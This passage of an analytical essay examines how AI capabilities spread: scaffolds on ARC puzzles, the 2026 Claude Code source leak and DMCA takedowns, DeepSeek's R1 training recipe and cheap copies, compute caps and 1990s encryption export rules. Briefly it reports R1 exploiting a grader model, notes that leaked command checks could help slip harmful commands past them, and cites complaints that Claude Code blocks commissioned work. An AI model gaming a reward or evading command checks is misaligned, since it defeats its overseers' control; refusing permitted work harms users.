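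A model without the program has to solve the map in a single pass, using a fixed number of layers however large the map is. Each layer does its calculations in parallel. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such a model can solve TC⁰. The street problem is as hard as any problem in another class, NL, which contains the problems a machine with very little memory can solve if it is allowed lucky guesses. Most theorists assume, without proof, that NL contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, no model with a fixed number of layers can solve every map in a single pass.

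The proof also covers models that first write a chain of reasoning whose length is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. There are so few possible chains of that length that a shallow circuit could check them all at once, so the model stays in TC⁰. For a map with 1,000 junctions, the input has about a million entries and the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so the theorem applies to chains of perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred tokens. According to ARC Prize, Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens on one ARC puzzle. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that today's reasoning models could carry out such a search within one long answer.

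The paper's experiment on competition mathematics is more informative about practice. It ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model that solved about 31% of the test problems by itself, in a tree of calls. First, 64 calls each attempted the problem. Then 16 calls each read four attempts and wrote a new solution, four calls did the same with those 16 solutions, and a last call wrote the final answer. These 85 calls raised the score to 43.6%, although no step checked whether anything was correct.

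They then trained copies of the model on transcripts of such runs to produce the whole process in one answer. The copies' scores levelled off near 36%, so training captured less than half of the scaffold's benefit. Adjusting more of the weights added only 2.2 points. A model with four billion parameters, trained on the transcripts, scored higher than the small model with the scaffold. On this test, a loop of 85 calls added somewhat less than the combination of moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and training on the transcripts.

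### Whether the base model sets the ceiling

A sceptic can accept these results and still argue that a scaffold only brings out what the model could already do, so a licence based on the model would catch everything that matters. Some failures support this argument. For 23 of the 167 public test inputs, none of the candidates in Land's system was right, and the judging calls repaired only one of those cases. All 29 attempts at the spaceship puzzle failed. In another puzzle, a key links symbols to colours, and the correct solution reverses it. Every model applied the key as before, so more attempts would probably have repeated the mistake.

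Strong models may also gain less from small scaffolds. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* reports a test of QED-Nano, a four-billion-parameter model trained specifically to write mathematical proofs. Trees of up to seven calls gave no improvement distinguishable from chance. A clear gain appeared only with three layers of three-way branching, which takes 40 calls.

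According to ARC Prize, current reasoning systems can reliably automate a task if the model already knows enough about the subject and the result can be checked. The puzzles meet both conditions unusually well. In one of ARC Prize's tests, Gemini 3's reasoning used the puzzles' standard colour code although the prompt had not mentioned it, which suggests that the model had seen many such puzzles in training. ARC Prize also describes the refinement scaffolds of 2025 as domain-specific. A gain of 20 points here therefore doesn't show that scaffolds would help as much with a task such as planning a laboratory experiment, where the check may take weeks and the model may lack the knowledge. Breaking into a computer system is more like the puzzles, because the attacker quickly finds out whether an attempt has worked.

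There is a ceiling on what a scaffold can get from a fixed model, but testing the model alone does not reveal it. GPT-5.2 alone solved 53% of the private puzzles. In the public run, the full system answered 77% of the test inputs correctly, and at least one candidate was correct for 86%. The two sets are similar in difficulty but not identical, and two other models contributed candidates in the public run. To find the limit, an examiner has to generate many varied attempts and look at the best of them, which takes far more compute than asking once. Even then, a better scaffold might lead the model to an answer it never gave during the test.

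### Models that write their own scaffolds

People designed all the scaffolds described so far, although Land used AI models to write the code and compare possible designs. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which the model could write and run programs in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Here Astra built much of the scaffold itself, with a different one for each game. Its tools included programs for reading the board, models of the game's rules, search procedures and files of notes.

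One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then added one for the rules of combat and another to predict the patrols' movements. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened on the board. This is the same cycle of guessing and checking that Poetiq's engineers had designed by hand, except that the model produced it during the task.

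ARC Prize's report includes no PRO-LONG score, so the size of the benefit is unknown, and Astra was building tools for one game at a time, not a general method it could reuse. The example still weakens the case for controlling scaffolds by keeping their designs secret. A user of such a model may not need Land's paper or Poetiq's code, because the model can write a workable scaffold once it has somewhere to run programs and enough compute to test them.

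## The Claude Code leak of March 2026: takedowns against copying

Land and Poetiq gave their scaffolds away, but Anthropic kept the source code of Claude Code, its commercial scaffold, private until the end of March 2026. It then published the code by mistake and used copyright law to get copies removed. Claude Code is a programming assistant. A developer describes a task, and the software has one of Anthropic's Claude models read files, edit them and run commands until the work is done. By February it was earning at a rate of $2.5 billion a year, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026), so Anthropic had the motive and the means to contain the leak.

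### From upload to rewrite

Software companies often condense a program before they ship it, which makes the code very hard for people to read. A source map is a file that links the condensed code back to the original, and developers use it to find bugs. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code shipped with its source map. According to *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026), npm, the public registry that distributed the package, recorded the upload at 22:36 UTC on 30 March, though most reports date it to 31 March. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that a release involved a few manual steps and that the team had got one wrong.

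The mistake took almost ten hours to become widely known. VentureBeat (2026) reported that by 08:23 UTC on 31 March, Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, had posted the discovery on X with a download link. The source map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The archive held about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code.

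Within hours, developers had put copies on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Users there can star a project to bookmark it or fork it to make a linked personal copy. One public copy of the leaked code passed 84,000 stars and 82,000 forks, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic withdrew the faulty package and released version 2.1.89 at 23:32 UTC on 31 March, 25 hours after the original upload.

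By then a rewrite was spreading too. Sigrid Jin, a South Korean developer, rebuilt the core of the program in Python with oh-my-codex, a tool that coordinates OpenAI's coding agents, and published the result as claw-code "before sunrise" (Shrivastava, *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*). Shrivastava describes the rewrite as a response to Anthropic's takedown notices, while Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, describes it as a response to notices that developers expected. Either way, the rewrite took hours. Jin said that free credits from xAI, the Anthropic competitor behind the Grok models, had been a great help.

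### How many copies the notices reached

Anthropic relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets a copyright holder demand that a website remove infringing material. The holder identifies the work and the copies and vouches for the notice under penalty of perjury. The website must then act quickly, without waiting for a judge to review the claim, to keep its own protection from liability.

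Many accounts of the leak give a figure of about 8,000, but they disagree on what it counts. Jenkins writes of 8,100 notices. Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, refers to more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations". According to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, GitHub recorded a takedown against an "entire network of 8.1K repositories", or project folders. So the figure counts repositories, many of which were ordinary forks of a public Anthropic repository and did not contain the leaked code.

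Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, about 1% of the repositories covered by the first takedown. GitHub could then restore the rest.

GitHub's rules probably explain the excess. GitHub promised in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) to leave forks online unless a notice explicitly included them, but one notice can include them all. After an earlier Anthropic notice, in March 2025, GitHub (2025) disabled a network of 438 repositories because it had more than 100 members and Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed as much as the original. Jenkins reports that 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories in 2025, or about 18 repositories per notice. The procedure is fast because nobody has to check the contents of each repository.

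The rewrite was still online at the end of April, when Jenkins found it with a disclaimer that the project now centred on its own Python code. *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026) reports that by June it had more than 193,000 stars and its developers had moved the main program to another language, Rust. It could also work with models from other companies or models on the user's own machine. However, the project's introduction described it as closer to a public exhibit than a product and sent people with real work to do to two other projects, which had 889 and 511 stars. Many people evidently bookmarked claw-code without planning to use it.

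### What leaked

The leak exposed Claude Code's scaffold but not the model. According to AI Central's *Anthropic Goes Open Source* (2026), a central program divides a request into smaller tasks and hands them to sub-agents. Each sub-agent is a separate series of calls to the model, with its own working text and list of permitted tools. The sub-agents run in parallel, and the central program checks and combines their results.

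VentureBeat considers the memory design the most significant part of the leak for competitors. A long session fills up with old material that confuses the model, so Claude Code keeps its memory in three layers. The model always sees a short index that records only where information is stored, in about 150 characters per entry. It opens the detailed notes when it needs them, and it searches old transcripts for particular terms and never rereads them in full. The software updates the index only after successfully writing a file, so failed attempts don't end up in the memory. The instructions also tell the model to treat its notes as hints and check them against the actual code.

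More than 2,500 lines of the leaked code check commands before the software runs them on a user's computer. These lines are useful both to an honest competitor and to anyone trying to get a harmful command past the checks. The code also contained switches for unreleased features, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is away.

Claude's weights never left Anthropic's servers. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Secret Roadmap of Claude Code* compares the leak to finding the blueprints of a cockpit without the engine. Anyone who wanted to run the leaked program with Claude still had to send every request to Anthropic, which could refuse it.

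Some know-how was probably also missing. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* points out that code recovered from a released package may lack the project's history, its tests and the reasons for each change. A reader could see the memory design Anthropic settled on, but not necessarily the ones it tried and dropped. Land's publication on the ARC puzzles, by contrast, included the failures.

### Why copyright does not protect the method

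Copyright protects how an idea is expressed, not the idea itself. In a program, the expression is mainly the text of the code and sometimes its detailed structure. Anthropic can therefore use copyright against someone who copies the files that manage Claude Code's memory, but not against someone who writes a new program that keeps a short index in the model's context and fetches the details on demand.

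However, Freire (2026) explains in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* that code translated into another programming language can still be a derivative work, which needs the owner's permission, if it carries over protected expression. Protected expression can include architecture and structure, even when no line is the same.

Companies traditionally avoid this problem with a clean-room rewrite. One team studies the original and writes down what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from that description. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 US appeals case that Jenkins cites, an Altai employee had copied parts of a Computer Associates program into Altai's. Altai then assigned the rewrite to programmers who had not worked on the earlier version and kept the copied code away from them. The court found that their version did not infringe.

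Jin called claw-code a clean-room rewrite too, but described a session that started with reading the structure of the original, which is not a clean room in the traditional sense. That alone doesn't settle whether the rewrite infringes, since a person who has read a program may still write one that copies only its ideas. Freire thinks Anthropic could have a case against the rewrite, but a harder one than against exact copies. Jenkins leans towards calling the rewrite a derivative work and notes that nobody has tested the question in court.

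The use of AI on both sides makes the question harder. Anthropic's code was reportedly about 90% AI-written, and US law grants copyright only to human authors. Freire argues that the human engineers' choices in selecting and arranging the code could still be protected, which would leave Anthropic with a narrower copyright. A court would then have to identify those choices before deciding whether Jin had copied them.

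It is unclear what would count as a clean-room rewrite when AI agents do the work. One agent could read the original and write a specification, and another could write code from it, all within an hour. But the second agent's training data may have included the original. A dispute in March 2026 over chardet, a widely used program that detects text encodings, raised a similar problem. Its maintainers released what they called a ground-up rewrite under a more permissive licence. Willison, a programmer who follows such cases on his blog, quotes the original author, Mark Pilgrim, who objected that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights. If courts accept the two-agent method, copyright will give a published scaffold very little protection, because a clean-room rewrite will cost a few dollars instead of months of salaries.

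Trade-secret law covers methods, but only while they are secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't generally know it. Competitors may still discover it independently or by taking a product apart. The act can also apply to people who knew, or should have known, that they had received a secret through someone's mistake, so Anthropic might have had a claim against an early downloader who put the code to commercial use. That claim weakens as more people read the code, and someone who learned about the three-layer memory from a news article has not really stolen anything. Anything the archive did not contain, such as software on Anthropic's servers, can remain a trade secret.

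### Scaffolds that anyone could already copy

Competitors did not have to wait for the leak to learn how to build a coding agent. For Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, a software company audited 246 open-source repositories that were, or contained, harnesses for software development. These four all started at least eleven months before the leak:

| Open-source agent | First commit (recorded change) | Stars, September 2026 | Commits |
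|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 16 March 2023 | 187,000 | 9,000 |
| OpenHands | 13 March 2024 | 88,000 | 8,300 |
| opencode | 21 March 2025 | 208,000 | 16,000 |
| Codex, OpenAI's agent | 16 April 2025 | 119,000 | 11,000 |

The commit counts show that people keep working on these programs. The stars show interest, but claw-code is a good reason not to treat them as a count of users.

The dates also suggest that Anthropic's secrecy had limited value. Its public repository for Claude Code dates from 22 February 2025. The first commit to opencode, an open-source competitor, came 27 days later, and OpenAI's Codex, also open source, followed within two months. The secrecy was also incomplete from the start. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that an early version of Claude Code exposed its source in February 2025, and outsiders had since reverse-engineered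 parts of the program.

### Whether competitors gained

VentureBeat wrote that competitors could now build similar agents "with a fraction of the R&D budget", and Axios called the leak a free engineering education. Both made these judgements almost immediately, before anyone could have measured an effect, and apparently nobody has measured one since. A reasonable test would be to run the same model on the same tasks in a competitor's scaffolds from before the leak and a few months after it, and compare the improvement with the competitor's earlier rate of improvement. Even this would not distinguish between ideas the competitor took from Anthropic and ideas it would have had anyway.

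Competitors could have gained a fair amount from studying the leaked code. Zaninotto cites a test in which one model solved between 68% and 88% of 25 programming tasks, depending on which of eight harnesses it ran in. A competitor with a poor scaffold might have solved several more tasks in 25 after studying a good one, and a competitor with a good scaffold might have gained less. I suspect the leak saved some teams weeks or months of work on memory and permissions but gave nobody a capability that was otherwise out of reach.

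The leak spread the know-how to China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Chinese developers published detailed analyses of the code, according to AI Central. They still could not officially use Claude, but they could apply what they had read to other models.

### Secrecy and private law as a brake

Keeping this scaffold secret was unusually hard because Claude Code runs on the customer's computer. Anthropic had to send every user a condensed copy, and one packaging mistake was enough to expose the rest. A scaffold that runs only on the developer's servers is easier to protect, as the model weights were. The case is therefore strong evidence against trying to restore secrecy after publication, but only weak evidence against trying to keep a scaffold secret beforehand.

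The notices may have had some effect on companies with lawyers and customers, which would take a legal and commercial risk by pasting Anthropic's code into a product. They could do little to stop someone who had saved a copy and did not fear a lawsuit. Copyright also restricts copying only when the owner wants to stop it, and the licences for Poetiq's scaffold and many open-source agents allow copying. A regulator that considered one of these programs dangerous could not send a DMCA notice on the owner's behalf. It would need its own power to order the removal, and in the United States such an order would have to survive a free-speech challenge.

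A company that serves a model has more control over how people use it. Around 27 October 2026, Anthropic began instructing Claude Code not to recreate specific existing games, according to a user's post reproduced in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026). Users reportedly cannot switch the instruction off. Parreno attributes it to fear of copyright lawsuits, and *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints that it also blocks commissioned work. Anthropic could presumably send a similar instruction against rewriting leaked software, but that would not have stopped claw-code, which Jin built with OpenAI's agents.

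## Reasoning recipes: from OpenAI's o1 to open copies

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, faced an open competitor within about four months, even though OpenAI had made no packaging mistake like the one that exposed Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI announced what o1 could do in September 2024 but withheld most details of its training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a working training recipe, along with a model that matched o1 in mathematics. About a week later, a team at Berkeley had a miniature version running for a claimed $30. Unlike a prompt, such a recipe requires model weights that the user can change and chips for the training.

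### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1 on 12 September 2024, gave only an outline of the method. OpenAI had improved the model's chain of thought with large-scale reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward in the model's attempts. Scores rose steadily with more of this training and with more computing time per question. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised o1's score to 83%.

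OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or the amount of compute. It published a few sample chains of thought but otherwise chose to show users only a summary written by the model. One reason was safety. OpenAI wanted to monitor the raw chain for signs of manipulation, so it did not want to train the model to make that text presentable, and it did not want users to see the text without that training. It also cited "competitive advantage". A strong model's chains of thought can be used to train a weaker model, as Google's experience soon confirmed.

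Competitors still learned from the announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked at scale, and that longer thinking kept improving performance.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and released the weights. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, its own language model, and first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without any examples of reasoning for the model to imitate. One training step went as follows:

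1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A short template told it to reason first and then give a final answer.
2. A program checked the answers. In mathematics it compared the final result with the known one, and for programming problems it ran the code on test cases. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did the right format. Nothing graded the reasoning itself.
3. The program compared each answer with the others to the same question. It subtracted the group's average reward and divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread.
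4. Training changed the weights so that the text of above-average answers became more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely. A limit on how much each change in probability could count, and a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, kept the updates from going too far.

DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

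The score from step 3, which DeepSeek calls the advantage, is A = (r − mean) / std, where r is the reward of one answer. Suppose the question is the Game of 24 puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13, and four of the 16 answers reach 24. All 16 have the right format, so the correct ones get 2 points and the wrong ones get 1. The average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (2 − 1.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (1 − 1.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The point for format makes no difference here, because every answer received it.

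The same formula gives rare successes a great deal of weight:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | none to discourage |

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. The method can therefore only build on correct answers that the model already finds sometimes. If the model has a 15% chance of solving a question, a group of 16 answers will contain at least one correct answer 93% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, that happens less than 2% of the time. DeepSeek attributes its base model's ability to make plausible first attempts to its training data, which included a lot of mathematics and code.

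R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote among 16 answers brought it to 86.7%. Its answers grew longer, and late in training it began to write "wait" and go back over its equations. DeepSeek presents this as something the model developed by itself, which is mostly fair, but DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 steps, and both the length and the score jumped at that point.

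R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and ran reinforcement learning again. It then fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning examples, which DeepSeek made by having an intermediate model answer each question several times and keeping only the correct answers. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

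R1 matched o1 in mathematics, scoring 79.8% on the AIME against o1's 79.2%, and nearly matched it in competitive programming. It was behind on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (71.5% against 75.7%), and far behind on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek used OpenAI's reported scores for o1 because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

DeepSeek puts the cost at $294,000, assuming $2 an hour for 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. This covers reinforcement learning and data preparation, but not training the base model or the trial runs on a smaller one.

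Like Land, DeepSeek published some of what went wrong. If the limit on probability changes is too tight, the model learns poorly, and if it is too loose, training can become unstable. When another model graded the answers for helpfulness, R1's reward kept rising while it got worse at programming, because it had learned to exploit the grader.

### Small copies, and what they copied

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest recipe that worked. They collected 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model answer them. Google's service returned the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The researchers threw out questions that two smaller models could solve and picked 1,000 from 50 fields, favouring those with long chains of reasoning. Then they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to reproduce Gemini's reasoning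 and answers. This took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At the price DeepSeek assumed, that would cost $14, not counting the Gemini answers or the experiments that led to the final recipe.

They added a trick that doesn't change the model's weights. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the stop signal and inserts the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then counted again after the "Wait" and found three. Doing this two or four times helped, but the gains had levelled off by six, and blocking the signal too often could send the model into loops.

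Fine-tuning raised the AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%, and adding "Wait" raised it to 56.7%. These scores correspond to 8, 15 and 17 correct answers out of 30. OpenAI's o1-preview, the early version of o1, had scored 44.6%. The copy's lead of three or four problems over o1-preview in a single run could be luck, but luck is a much less likely explanation for the improvement from 8 to 17. On GPQA Diamond, the copy scored 59.6%, well short of o1-preview's 73.3%.

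Only about 54% of the 1,000 worked solutions were correct, according to an automatic grader, so the model must have been learning a way of working more than the mathematics itself. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result as a sign that the ability to reason is already latent in the pretrained weights. Picking 1,000 questions at random, or only for length or variety, lowered the AIME score by around 30% on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. Muennighoff and colleagues published their selected list, which is itself elicitation know-how.

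Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Berkeley instead copied DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a small scale in *TinyZero*. They used Countdown, a number game much like the Game of 24 but with a target that can vary. Their published commands use two graphics chips. Tom's Hardware (*AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*) reported that a model with three billion parameters learned to search for solutions and check them. Mindplex quotes Pan as saying that a model with half a billion parameters only guessed and stopped, and that searching began at 1.5 billion. That fits the first row of the table above, since reinforcement learning has nothing to reward when a model almost never succeeds. Pan also warned that the team had tested the recipe only on Countdown, not on reasoning in general.

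Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, set out to rebuild the whole method in public in a project called Open R1. According to the plan reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the team would first train small models on R1's outputs, then repeat the pure reinforcement learning, and finally go through all the training stages from a base model. The team expected to need large new datasets for the second step because DeepSeek had not supplied its training questions. It completed the first step on 26 May 2025, four months after R1's release. The resulting model reasons as well as a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, according to Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*.

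| Copy | Starting model | Training material | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 examples from Gemini | 16 H100s for 26 minutes | AIME score from 26.7% to 56.7% |
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5 models, including one with 3 billion parameters | Countdown puzzles with an automatic check | 2 chips, about $30 | Search and self-checking, in Countdown only |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000 checked examples from R1 | Published commands assume 8 H100s | Similar to DeepSeek's own 7-billion model |

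All three projects started from Alibaba's models, whose training had cost far more than the recipe, and two also used a stronger model's reasoning as training data. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a later version of s1 replaced Gemini's examples with ones from R1. R1 may have had some indirect help of this kind too. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add any on purpose. OpenAI protected the text of o1's reasoning by hiding it, but this could not protect the recipe once Google and DeepSeek offered similar material.

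Where outsiders could repeat the tests, they got scores fairly close to those reported. *Open-R1*, an early progress report from Hugging Face, retested DeepSeek's small models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The smallest scored 81.6% instead of the reported 83.9%, the next 91.8% instead of 92.8%, and a larger one slightly above its reported score. Open models compare less well with closed ones on new or private tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between them by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because the companies that host open models for private testing do not always run them at full quality. Test questions may also have been in the training data. DeepSeek admits that its filter could not catch paraphrased questions, so scores on older benchmarks may be too high.

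### What a four-month lag measures

R1 came out about four months after o1-preview. By contrast, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, GPT-4 had no open equal for more than a year. However, R1 did not fully catch up on that article's own test, which has models write machine-learning code.

DeepSeek already had a head start when OpenAI announced o1, so the four months it took to release R1 are only a rough measure of how long it takes to copy a secret. Its researchers had already developed GRPO and were finishing a strong base model, which came out in December 2024. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the R1 method it had worked out before September, so OpenAI's secrecy may have set DeepSeek back by some months of experiments, or by very little.

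The more recent estimates of the lag have the same problem. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, the gap was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer and longer estimates for some skills, with six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a test of visual and spatial reasoning.

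These figures describe whole models, which depend on other things besides the recipe, such as compute. Epoch estimates the training compute of several leading open models from late 2025 and early 2026 at 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and that of GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. An open developer that knew all of OpenAI's methods could still lag because it had a tenth of the compute. It could also catch up without learning any of them, by training on a closed model's outputs or finding a different method that works as well.

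The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Epoch's table lists OpenAI's o3 model as made public on 20 December 2024, but the version Epoch tested as released in April 2025. A lag counted from release leaves out the months in which a developer already has a model and outsiders don't. yaroslavvb (2026) also points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that an open model can match an older closed model and still be behind the frontier. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 equalled a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, with an index score of 51, but the best closed model had by then reached 60.

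A developer that announces a reasoning breakthrough and hides the details probably has a few months before an open model does something similar. This estimate is based on one important recipe, during a period when several well-funded companies chose to release their weights. If they stopped, open models would fall further behind even if every recipe were public.

### When withholding has slowed others down

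Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* found that 23 months passed between OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and the first successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B. OpenAI had published most of the method, so the delay is weak evidence for secrecy. The main obstacle was compute, followed by a shortage of people with the skill to train such large models. The study did not find a lack of algorithmic ideas to be a serious obstacle. GPT-3's final training run cost an estimated $12 million, and the whole project about $49 million. Two years later, better chips and public software had helped cut the cost of Meta's final run to about $1.7 million.

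Most of that obstacle is gone for a reasoning recipe, because somebody else has paid for the base model and released it, and the recipe itself costs between a few dollars and a few hundred thousand dollars. The 23 months therefore show how long a lack of compute and experience can delay a copy, but they are weak evidence of the effect of hiding a method.

According to the same study, by Rethink Priorities, DeepMind had produced Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. The study estimates that OpenAI held back its paper for about four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine, both partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. It also estimates that, without the publications, another developer would have needed about six months, with a range of one to 18, to discover GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind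 it. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves with size, data and compute. Top developers such as Google already had the chips and engineers, but they had lacked the insight that such models were useful and that making them larger would predictably help.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 revealed the equivalent insight for reasoning. To keep the longest possible lead, a laboratory would have to hide the result as well as the recipe, which is hard for a company that wants to sell the model.

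Labs have nevertheless become more secretive, as Rethink Priorities had expected in 2022. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers. OpenAI was still hiding its models' reasoning in September 2026. Even basic facts about closed models have become scarce. Epoch AI's May 2026 table gives training-compute figures for DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, all open models from late 2025, but none for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5.

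A six-month embargo is about as long as the lags Epoch measures. It can preserve a commercial lead, or give a developer time to test its own model against a new technique before outsiders apply it to theirs. But an embargo doesn't stop competitors from finding the technique themselves, and one of them may publish it, as DeepSeek did.

### Where a cap can still bite

An H100 or H800 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. The s1 training run therefore used at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 1/400,000 of the EU's current threshold of 10^25 and too little for any cap on large training runs to cover.

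R1's recipe took much more compute. Its 147,000 chip-hours amount to at most 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per training token), so the recipe added at most a sixth. Anyone who downloaded DeepSeek's base model and repeated the whole procedure would probably stay below the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers.

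Even with the reasoning recipe included, R1's compute was well under the main threshold. Epoch estimates that the May 2025 update of R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total, about a fifth of the 2.1 × 10^25 for the original GPT-4. R1 scored 142 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. The reasoning recipe, better data and a more efficient design all contributed to that difference. A cap set at GPT-4's level of compute would have allowed a considerably better model two years later.

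A cap low enough to forbid the base model could still have stopped R1. A reasoning recipe needs weights that already produce some correct answers, and Pan's half-billion-parameter model shows that some weights aren't good enough. A limit on reinforcement learning alone could also have covered DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero, which used 512 chips for eight days. An inspector can find a cluster of that size much more easily than 16 chips rented for half an hour. Such limits would also make the next recipe harder to invent, because that takes many failed runs as well as the successful one.

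These controls become much less effective once a strong reasoning model has open weights. People can use the model without further training, and they can cheaply train smaller models on its answers. A cap passed today could keep future base models from getting stronger, but it would leave Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on the computers of everyone who has downloaded them. Developers keep more control over closed models. Outsiders can apply a new training recipe to a closed model only if its developer offers fine-tuning as a service, and the developer can inspect the data they send.

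## Encryption code in the 1990s and today's export rules on published technology

A government could try to stop a recipe like DeepSeek's from spreading by requiring a licence to publish it. The United States did this with encryption software until 2000. It classed the software as a weapon and required permission to send it abroad or post it where foreigners could download it. People who wanted strong encryption got it anyway, but the rules probably kept it out of ordinary products for several years. Current US export law barely restricts published technology, and most elicitation know-how is published.

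### Software as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies depend on reading foreign messages, and officials feared that good encryption would prevent this. The State Department therefore licensed exports of encryption software under its arms export rules. At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, whose Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover non-military goods, software and technology.

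In June 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it on American online forums, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had exported it illegally. They closed the case in January 1996 without charges, though even a conviction could not have recalled the copies.

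Source code is the text of a program in a language that programmers can read. Under the Commerce Department's rules, as the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) describes them, anyone could export source code printed in a book, but exporting the same code on a floppy disk required a licence. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, PGP's supporters took a newer version to Europe as thousands of printed pages, and volunteers there scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. This was legal and mainly took time. The government had reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan, so even the exemption for books was a little uncertain.

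### Bernstein and his four pages of code

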